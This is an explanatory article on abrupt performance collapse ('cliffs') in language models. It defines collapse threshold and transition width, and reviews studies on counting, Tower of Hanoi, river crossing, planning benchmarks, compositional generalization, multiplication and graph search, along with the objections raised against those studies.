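# Abrupt performance collapse in language models, and how to find it before deployment

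## What is a performance cliff?

Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, counts a row of identical letters correctly up to a length of 317, apart from a few isolated errors. A little beyond that length, nearly all its answers are wrong (Dai and Fan, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, 2026).

A drop like this is a performance cliff, where success falls from high to low over a small increase in difficulty. The collapse threshold is the difficulty at which the success rate falls below a stated level, which is 50% unless the text gives another. The transition width is the increase in difficulty over which success falls from 80% to 20%, and it is easiest to compare across tasks as a fraction of the collapse threshold. Dai and Fan tested 205 models and defined each model's limit similarly, as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. In the median case,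 success fell from above 80% to below 20% over an increase in length equal to a tenth of that limit, or about 32 letters for a model with a limit of 317.

Both numbers depend on a difficulty axis, a measurable property of the task that a tester can raise step by step, such as the number of letters, the number of disks in a puzzle or the length of a plan. Everything else should stay the same along the axis, which is easy to get wrong. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports accuracy over five levels of severity, but level 5 also introduces questions with impossible premises, which every model failed almost completely. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on unaltered questions to 65% at level 5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94% to 46%, with most of the loss at the last step. Because that step added a different kind of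 question, the drops are weak evidence of how the models handle harder versions of the same question.

A model's threshold also depends on the task format. One leading model in Dai and Fan's study counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did. The 50% cutoff is a convention. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting in images, uses 80% instead and puts the limit of Gemini 3.7 Flash at 150 dots, with an uncertainty range from 100 to 200. Every model reached its cliff at a lower count in photographs.

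### What the tests measure

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It adds one token to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text. An early mistake in a long answer therefore becomes part of the input used to generate later tokens.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, usually by rewarding correct results, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are its chain of thought. Many current models let a user or tester switch the reasoning off.

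A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers, and a model's score on it is usually the share it gets right. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) objects that such averages obscure how success changes with difficulty. A score of 70% could come from a model that has a 70% chance of solving each problem, or from one that solves every problem up to a certain size and none above it.

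Most of the relevant tests use exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right. In the counting test, when the true total is 317, 316 is as wrong as 50. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scoring to long outputs. The model must replace every letter in a string according to a fixed rule, and one wrong letter fails the whole string.

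### Three curves that look alike

Performance cliffs appear on a curve of success against task difficulty for a fixed model. People confuse this curve with two others that often have a similar S shape but rise instead of fall.

One of these holds the task fixed and plots success against model size or the amount of training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, has a tidy example. Its authors followed models through training and fitted their progress with a sigmoid:

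$$y = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta (x - x_0)}}$$

Here $x$ is the logarithm of the number of training tokens, $x_0$ is the location of the transition and $\beta$ is its slope. On a curve that runs from 0 to 1, $x_0$ is the 50% point, and the 20% and 80% points are about $2.8/\beta$ apart. So $x_0$ and $\beta$ describe where the transition happens and how sharp it is, as collapse threshold and transition width do on a different axis. A sudden rise on this curve is called an emergent ability. The scoring rule can produce some of the suddenness, as *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows for answers that count only when several fields are all correct.

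A jump in performance with more training or a larger model does not show how the finished model will behave on larger problems. The larger of two models is not always better, even at the same difficulty. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of algorithmic puzzles, a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) solved 97% of puzzles on boards of size 5, while a model from another developer with 14 billion solved 93%.

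The remaining curve plots the best score so far against release date, as charts of AI progress usually do, and each new point can be a different model. Dai and Fan's data can be plotted in a similar way, using medians instead of best scores. Across release years, the median counting limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew about 80-fold. Individual models still collapsed steeply, and their collapses lined up when Dai and Fan rescaled each record by the model's own limit. Progress over time can therefore move a cliff outward without making it less steep.

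### Abrupt on which scale?

How abrupt a collapse looks can depend heavily on the axis used for difficulty, as the Tower of Hanoi shows. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of $n$ disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the work. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of reasoning models on this puzzle, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near-perfect at 5 disks and began to fail at 8. An increase of three disks lengthens the shortest solution from 31 moves to 255.

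Suppose a model solves 80% of Tower of Hanoi instances with seven disks and 20% with eight. Measured in disks, the transition width is 1 and the threshold is near 7.5, so the relative width is about 0.13, which looks like a cliff. Measured in moves, the same drop occurs between 127 and 255, and the relative width is about 0.7, which looks more gradual.

Such a change of units leaves the collapse threshold at the same point, because a given number of disks always translates into the same number of moves, but it changes the width of the collapse. A claim that performance falls abruptly therefore means little without a stated axis. For tasks made of many steps, the number of steps is usually the more informative axis, since it tracks the work the model has to do.

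Even with a sensible axis, researchers use the word "cliff" for quite different things. Hou and colleagues describe an "accuracy cliff" in five models from 2025, which they tested on letter replacement, addition and a multiplication task from quantum mechanics. On all 19 of their curves, accuracy falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of error. That is a lenient standard, because a constant risk would give a relative width of 2, and a curve can be clearly narrower than that and still be far from steep. For example, a relative width of 1 could mean 80% success at half the threshold and 20% at one and a half times the threshold, a threefold rise in difficulty. The median relative width in the counting study was about 0.1. No agreed cut-off separates a cliff from a slope, so the width is worth reporting alongside the label.

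By contrast, average accuracy in *PRIME* fell from 97.7% on boards of size 4 to 79.4% on boards of size 12. That is only just below 80%, the point from which the transition width is measured. There is no collapse threshold within the tested range.

Utsho and colleagues prefer to define the threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls most steeply. This definition doesn't depend on an arbitrary 50%, but even a gentle slope has a steepest point, so finding one is no evidence of a cliff. The steepest point can also shift when difficulty is measured in moves instead of disks. The 50% rule seems the safer default, but it needs to be corrected for guessing. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions on which random guessing scores one third. A model that has failed completely still gets about 33% on them and will not normally fall to 20%. The natural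 halfway mark is therefore two thirds, midway between guessing and a perfect score. Instead of a single threshold, the paper marks intervals of difficulty within which accuracy drops sharply. The data support an interval better than an exact threshold when each point pools a range of difficulties.

### The "difficulty cliff" in Reasoning Gym

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. They tested models on an easy and a hard version of each task and reported a "difficulty cliff". From the easy version to the hard one, the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on code tasks, 33.8% on graph problems and 25.6% on algorithms. Those of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell by 61.8%, 29.6% and 27.9%. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage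 points or shares of the easy score.

The losses are large on either reading. They do not show a cliff in the sense defined above, because two measurements fix only the total drop. The following invented example has two models with identical scores at the ends of the axis:

| Difficulty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (easy) | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 75% | 95% |
| 30 | 50% | 94% |
| 40 | 25% | 6% |
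| 50 (hard) | 5% | 5% |

A tester who runs only the easy and the hard setting sees both models lose 90 points. Model A declines steadily, with a relative width of about 0.8. Model B loses nearly all of those points between difficulties 30 and 40, so its relative width is at most a third. This difference would matter a great deal to someone who wants to use these models at difficulty 30.

Reasoning Gym's easy and hard settings are far apart, and the gap between them is hard to express on a single axis. For the shortest-path task, the grid has 5 to 8 rows and columns in the easy version and 25 to 50 in the hard one, which gives at least nine times as many cells. For polynomial multiplication, the hard version raises the number of polynomials, the number of terms, the size of the coefficients and the degree all at once. A few settings are easier in the hard version. The small sudoku, for example,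 has 8 to 12 empty cells in the easy version and 6 to 10 in the hard one. The code category, where the loss is greatest, consists of two tasks. One moves from difficulty 1 to 2 and the other from −1 to 7, each on its own scale, and the reported figure averages the two.

Testing whether performance follows the sigmoid above takes roughly five levels at minimum. The curve has four unknowns: the upper plateau, the lower plateau, the location of the fall and its slope. Four levels can determine these, but a fifth is needed to check whether the curve has the right shape. Utsho and colleagues used at least five levels for each of their puzzles, so their design is about the smallest that could work.

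Even five levels are not enough if they are in the wrong places. If success is above 80% at one level and below 20% at the next, the transition is no wider than the gap between them, but we can't tell how much narrower it is. Showing that the relative width is at most a tenth around a threshold of 317 requires neighbouring levels no more than about 32 apart in that region. Each level also needs enough attempts. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 for each model at each puzzle size. With that many attempts, the margin of error at a true success rate of 50% is roughly 20 percentage points either way, which is enough to tell 80% from 20% but too coarse to trace the shape of the fall. Dai and Fan made a single attempt at every length and relied on results at neighbouring lengths instead of repeated attempts. When they scanned Fable 5 five more times around the transition, its limit came out between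 328 and 341, close to the original 317.

This comparison omits the intermediate difficulty levels, though Stojanovski and colleagues' library could generate them. The results show that the models of early 2025 did much worse on the hard settings, but not whether any model's performance dropped abruptly between the easy settings and the hard ones.

We need evidence on whether performance cliffs are real and whether an evaluator can find them before a deployed system is given problems just beyond its limit. A cliff is real if the drop persists under a fair scoring rule and when only the difficulty of the problems changes.

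## What happens when puzzles and planning problems get larger?

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Each puzzle has a number that sets its size. A simulator runs the model's list of moves and accepts it only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. The list does not have to be the shortest solution.

In Checker Jumping, *n* red checkers and *n* blue ones stand in a row with an empty space between the two colours, which must swap sides. A checker can only slide forward into the empty space or jump over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World starts with two stacks of lettered blocks and room for a third. The player moves one top block at a time until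 all the blocks form a single stack in a set order.

| Puzzle | Size | Moves in the shortest solution | Accuracy near zero from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | *n* disks | $2^n - 1$ | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | *n* checkers of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | *n* pairs | grows roughly in line with *n* | about 3 pairs (11 moves) |
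| Blocks World | *n* blocks | grows roughly in line with *n* | about 30 blocks |

The sizes in the last column vary somewhat between models. The paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also reports accuracy for o3-mini at two effort settings and for a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each answer could be up to 64,000 tokens long. The paper excludes answers that were not in the required format, so some sizes may have fewer than the intended 25 scored answers.

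On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did about as well as the reasoning models, sometimes better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Both kinds fell to about zero on large ones, though the reasoning models collapsed at a larger puzzle size. The same pattern appeared when both models in a pair had the same number of tokens and a puzzle counted as solved if any of several attempts worked.

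"Collapse" is a fair word for the end of these curves, but not for their whole length. The paper describes accuracy as declining progressively with size before the final drop. The decline is most gradual in Blocks World, where DeepSeek-R1 was already below the 50% threshold with 4 blocks, solving only 44.1% of attempts, but didn't reach zero until about 30 blocks. The drop is more abrupt in the Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models still succeeded more than half the time on puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but R1 was down to 18.2% at 8 disks and near zero at 9. Even so, the fall from above 50% to 18.2% spans roughly a doubling in the number of moves.

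The number of moves also isn't a reliable measure of difficulty across the four puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near-perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing puzzles that need only 11 moves. "The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. Another possible explanation is that a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas River Crossing requires some searching. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

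### Supplying the method and removing chance

Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for a solution to the prompt in two of the puzzles. Accuracy barely changed, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so difficulty working out a method probably doesn't explain the collapse.

For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the difficulty lies in carrying out the method. Critics objected that the models probably knew the recursive solution already, so the hint added nothing. The researchers responded by repeating the experiment on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the pseudocode they supplied for it is a backtracking search, which tries each legal move and goes back if it leads nowhere. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so this version doesn't separate finding a solution from executing it, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

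*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) has a cleaner version of the test. The puzzle always has ten disks, and the prompt asks only for the first *c* moves. The disks are labelled in random order, so a memorised solution won't work. The prompt also explains how to choose which disk to move, by writing the move number in binary and finding the lowest 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its lowest 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. Since the puzzle and the rule stay the same, a longer answer is enough to cause the drop, which the paper attributes to small random errors accumulating.

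The other control in the Apple study tested whether chance explains the collapse. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so a long answer gives it many opportunities for an unlucky pick. The study removed this randomness by having DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token. The model still collapsed on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi it failed at 8 disks, where it had reached 18.2% accuracy with sampling. In Blocks World it collapsed at 4 blocks.

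The collapse therefore doesn't require unlucky picks, and some randomness may even help. The control shows little more than that. There is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, and without sampling a model should answer it the same way every time, so 25 attempts give no more information than one. The 18.2% is also uncertain. No whole number of successes out of 25 gives that figure, though 4 out of 22 would, and with so few successes the apparent benefit of sampling could be luck.

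### Which objections hold?

The study drew objections within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, argues that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to save them. With a limit of 64,000 tokens and about 10 tokens per move, a full solution fits for 12 disks (roughly 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000).

This objection holds for 13 disks and more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from the later version of their paper. But it doesn't explain the collapse, which happens with fewer disks. A solution for 8 disks takes about 2,600 tokens, which leaves most of the budget for reasoning. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short, citing a replication in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". But if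 the lists had only been cut short, the moves in them would be correct, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the lists usually contained a wrong move long before the end.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks. Although no single answer had to be long, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, having trouble from 4 disks and often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or making progress.

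Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one, although the number of trials was small. I take this as evidence that the models know the method. It doesn't show that they can do the original task, because the program generates the moves, which is the part they were getting wrong.

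River Crossing has a more serious problem, because some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that a boat with $k$ places can carry any number of pairs across if $k$ is at least 4, but at most $2k - 1$ pairs if $k$ is smaller. With three places the limit is five pairs. The original Apple study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-place boat, and scored the models as failing to solve them.

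In the later version, Shojaee and colleagues restrict the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. The instances they excluded have no solution, but their response describes this vaguely, saying that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on. They add that most models already failed from three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. This is a valid defence of the result for the models they tested, but the result doesn't carry over to other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a boat for two, the size Apple used for three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its worst results came at five pairs with a boat for three.

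The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. Each actor always stays with their own agent, so the rule never comes into play. This routine is impossible with a boat for three, so the solver has to find one of the few sequences that work. The number of pairs is therefore not a proper measure of difficulty in River Crossing. Another flaw in Apple's version is that the boat grows from two places to three when the number of pairs goes from three to four. A drop in performance as pairs are added can't count as a performance cliff in the sense used here, even among the solvable puzzles.

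Lawsen's complaint about Blocks World is harder to settle. The prompt Lawsen quotes asks for the minimum number of moves, which is much harder than finding any solution, but the simulator accepts any valid solution. A model could therefore have used up its effort looking for a shortest solution that the scoring didn't require. The prompt in the later version of the paper asks only for a sequence of moves, though the general description of the puzzle still mentions the minimum. It's unclear which wording produced the published results.

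Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object mainly that Apple didn't let the models write and run code. In their own tests without tools, o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and in some runs it answered that this solvable puzzle was "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved it, typically by writing a program to search through the possible positions.

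Tools didn't prevent every failure. With 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, GPT-4o used code to carry out a faulty plan and returned an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model tested it, found the error and switched to moving whole pairs. Khan and colleagues report individual chat sessions, which show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

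Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning itself. They compare the objection about tools to a student's complaint that software could have done the integrals in a maths exam. Excluding tools is reasonable when testing what a model can do unaided, but Apple's thresholds are wrong for all four puzzles if the deployed system can run code.

Khan and colleagues also criticise the lack of error bars. The omission matters in the middle of the curves, where 25 attempts leave a wide margin of error, but much less near zero. If a model fails all 25 attempts, a true success rate above about 11% is unlikely. The evidence supports a collapse in unaided performance on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The River Crossing results don't support a claim about increasing size, and performance on Blocks World declines too gradually to count as a collapse.

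### Longer plans and renamed actions

Blocks World has also long been a test of planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. PlanBench, a common planning benchmark, gives a model the available actions, the starting state and the goal, and the model answers with a plan. A program can check the plan by carrying out each action in turn, rejecting any that the rules don't allow at that point, and comparing the final state with the goal.

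Some of PlanBench's problem sets disguise a familiar problem by renaming its objects and actions. Mystery Blocksworld, for instance, is Blocks World with the stacking vocabulary replaced. The logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program does just as well, but a language model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks should do worse.

Language models did badly on such tests from 2022 to 2024, and they failed almost completely when names in the problems were changed. Those scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without any planning aid, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, two of them disguised. Not all recent models do this well. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than inside the paper's framework of planning agents, where it solved every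 problem in three of the four sets.

A score near 100% on PlanBench is weak evidence about cliffs, because the problems are small. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a much harder test, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The test has 45 newly generated problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models worked without tools, and a program checked every plan. The paper's current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each model solved, with Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, for comparison.

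| Solver | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the names replaced by random strings, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have held up partly because it recognized some of the domains. In four of the eight, its reasoning text often identified the original domain from its structure, such as a grid with boxes to push. In the other four, it never identified the domain, but the number of problems it solved fell only from 141 to 134, so recognition can't explain most of its success there.

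Results varied widely by domain. In Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems, while the planning programs solved between 15 and 38. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the programs solved between 28 and 34. The total of 245 out of 360 is therefore a poor guide to performance in any one of the eight domains.

Models can clearly produce long plans. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 in Miconic, a domain about operating a lift. Some long plans weren't hard to find, as in the 100-pair River Crossing puzzle. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes many steps but hardly any search. Apple's Blocks World has only three positions for stacks, so models can't use that shortcut there. This difference makes it hard to compare the two results,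 or to conclude that the newer models have surpassed the limit Apple found.

How accuracy changes with plan length is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. Corrêa and colleagues plot plan lengths only for the problems that each model solved, but calculating a success rate at a given length also requires the number of problems of that length that the model failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems with their original names, but that total doesn't show whether the 11 it failed were the largest.

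### Have the limits moved?

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues published a test similar to the Apple study but broader. Its nine puzzles are the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, letter-for-digit arithmetic, logical formulas that the model must make true, and the Water Jug problem, in which the model must measure an exact amount using two jugs of known size. The six models include GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple study also tested.

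A separate program for each puzzle checks the answer against the rules, so a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the score. The Checker Jumping program, as printed, is slightly too lenient because it lets a checker jump over one of its own colour. This error could only raise scores.

These newer models still have limits, but the limits vary widely between puzzles. All six models solved Water Jug up to difficulty level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4. GPT-5 Pro solved the logical formulas up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3 onward. Hardly any model could solve even the easiest Sudoku, so that test started above their limit.

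Averaged over all puzzles and models, success fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. Utsho and colleagues describe the drops beyond the thresholds as "often exceeding 50%", without saying whether they mean percentage points or a share of the earlier score. They also don't give the number of attempts or the puzzle size at each level, so the Tower of Hanoi might gain one disk or four between levels 3 and 4. The study is decent evidence that models from late 2025 have limits on these puzzles, but weak evidence that they fail abruptly.

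Pushkin and Abbé (2026) give exact puzzle sizes in *LEAD*. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two Chinese reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the best strategy in the prompt and no tools. In one setup, each move came from a separate request that contained only the current position. The model answered each request repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

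With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13. Going from 11 to 12 increases the number of moves by only 17%, from 143 to 168, so this collapse is much clearer than any in the original Apple results. It also happens far beyond the 4 checkers of each colour at which Apple's models failed. The newer models don't account for all of that improvement, because they also had a proper strategy, separate requests and a vote on every move. The newest models in either study date from late 2025, so neither study shows how far the limits have moved since then.

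With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15 and 96% with 16. A tester who tried only even numbers up to 16 would have missed the failure at 15. Pushkin and Abbé trace such failures to a few positions where the model gives a wrong answer more than half the time, so adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. When they had the model work out eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, it solved every run with 15.

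## Why can a model handle each step and fail when more steps are combined?

On the Tower of Hanoi, models that had the rule for each move still failed when the answer needed many moves. Perhaps they lacked compositional generalization, the ability to solve new or deeper combinations of parts that a model learned separately, and could only reproduce combinations close to those in their training data.

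In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks can combine commands they have learned. They used SCAN, a small command language that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by JUMP. Anyone who has learned these can work out "jump twice" without having seen it. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. They held back different groups of commands from training and tested the networks on those.

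| Commands held back for the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only on its own | 90.3% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks handled "turn left" well because the turning action also appeared in other training commands, such as "walk left". The JUMP action appeared only in the command "jump" itself. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalize from examples of a combination, but they did not learn a rule for "twice" that applies to any verb.

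The network that did best across the experiments was much less accurate on commands requiring 26 actions than on those requiring 25, just past the longest training examples. Some of the errors came from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to English by having networks translate sentences into logical formulas. Accuracy was 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on new combinations. Training included sentences with up to two levels of nesting, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and every network scored close to zero on sentences with three to twelve levels. One of the networks was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

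The near-zero scores exaggerate the effect of depth. Deeply nested sentences also have long formulas, and the transformer got only 13% of long formulas right even when the nesting was familiar. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the formula notation strongly affected scores, so some of the failure came from the design of the test. The SCAN and COGS scores are also old and come from small networks trained from scratch. The networks in the main COGS experiments had about 10 million parameters, but a transformer five times larger did no better.

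### Multiplication as a graph of small steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, brought the question to large language models. They describe a task as a computation graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and each arrow shows which earlier results it depends on. A simplified graph for 7 × 49 has these steps:

1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63.
2. Write down the 3 and carry the 6.
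3. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
4. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
5. Put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Here the chain has four links, because step 3 doesn't need the results of steps 1 and 2. The graph grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 3-digit numbers requires 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two 5-digit numbers requires 25.

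Now suppose a model writes 7 × 9 = 73. It carries 7, adds it to 28 to get 35, and answers 353. Only the first step is a mistake, but it makes the carry, the sum and the answer wrong too. Dziri and colleagues call the first a local error and the others propagation errors. In the models' written work, the share of fully correct nodes fell towards zero as depth increased, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. This pattern is equally consistent with a model that knows the method but makes occasional mistakes and with one that doesn't know the method.

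"Faith and Fate" proposes that models succeed by matching fragments of the computation graph that they saw in training. It tests this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. Accuracy was near-perfect on the sizes in the training set and dropped sharply on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. The fragments needed for problems the model got right had also appeared more often in training than those needed for problems it got wrong. On 4-digit by 2-digit problems, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error, so the model probably hadn't obtained those answers from its working.

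The last result is good evidence that this model wasn't following the method it wrote down. The frequency result is weaker evidence because it is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier, with zeros or nothing to carry.

Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for eventual failure. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step and $c$ the highest chance of returning to a correct value after an error. The probability $s_n$ of being correct after $n$ steps then satisfies

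$$s_n \le (1 - \epsilon - c)\, s_{n-1} + c$$

and in the long run cannot stay above $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With a 2% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, that ceiling is about 5%. The argument applies to any system with a steady error rate, whether or not it matches fragments, and it predicts a gradual decline. With no recovery the relative width is 2, so something else has to make the drop abrupt.

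In 2023, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two 3-digit numbers and ChatGPT solved 55%, and accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers approached 5 digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of 3-digit products without writing any steps, but that even frontier models, the most capable available, still can't solve 5-digit products this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stay above 50% up to 8 digits, while smaller models collapse at 4 and every model fails at 15. The threshold for frontier models is therefore between 8 and 15 digits. The number of single-digit products needed rises from 64 to 225 over that range, so these figures don't show how abrupt the fall is.

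Language models aren't fully reliable even at addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on sums of up to 100 digits, and most made errors at just 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code.

A much smaller model shows one way that correct steps can end in a wrong answer. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a network of about 10.6 million parameters to split problems like 983 × 43 into simple products (900 × 40, 80 × 40 and so on) and add them up. The network got the simple products right and could add two numbers almost perfectly. But it scored 0% on whole problems, because the format made it combine several additions into one step, with as many as nine numbers to add at once. Writing out running totals would have been an obvious remedy.

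### Searching deeper graphs

Multiplication is a fixed procedure. In a search, the model also has to choose between possible next steps, and Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, measure how hard that choice is. Their task is to find a path through a graph, which the prompt gives as a list of one-way connections, or edges. Here is a small example, with a path to find from 5 to 6:

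5→3, 5→4, 3→6, 4→1, 2→3

One round of search from 5 reaches 3 and 4, and neither is the goal. A second round reaches the goal, 6, through 3, and reaches 1 through 4, which shows that the right first move is to 3. The lookahead is the number of search rounds needed to identify the right next move, which is 2 here. The number of branches is the number of edges leaving the start, also 2. In a chain with no branches, the lookahead is always 1, however long the chain, because there is only one possible move.

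By this measure, an established benchmark turned out to be easy. On the hard part of NLGraph, a set of graph problems in text form, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, against 79% for DeepSeek-V3 and 75% for GPT-4o. The graphs have at least 26 nodes, and each possible edge exists with a probability of at least 0.3. In random graphs with $N$ nodes and edge probability $p$, the average shortest path has a length of about

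$$\frac{\ln N - 0.577}{\ln (pN)} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which comes to 1.8 for 26 nodes and a probability of 0.3. Lookahead can't exceed path length, so most of these problems require hardly any search.

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, with 2,220 examples and lookaheads from 2 to 800. The start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, and there are 10 examples for each combination of branches and lookahead. A model has to give the whole path. Every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than the others, but their accuracy dropped at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the examples with two branches and none of the rest.

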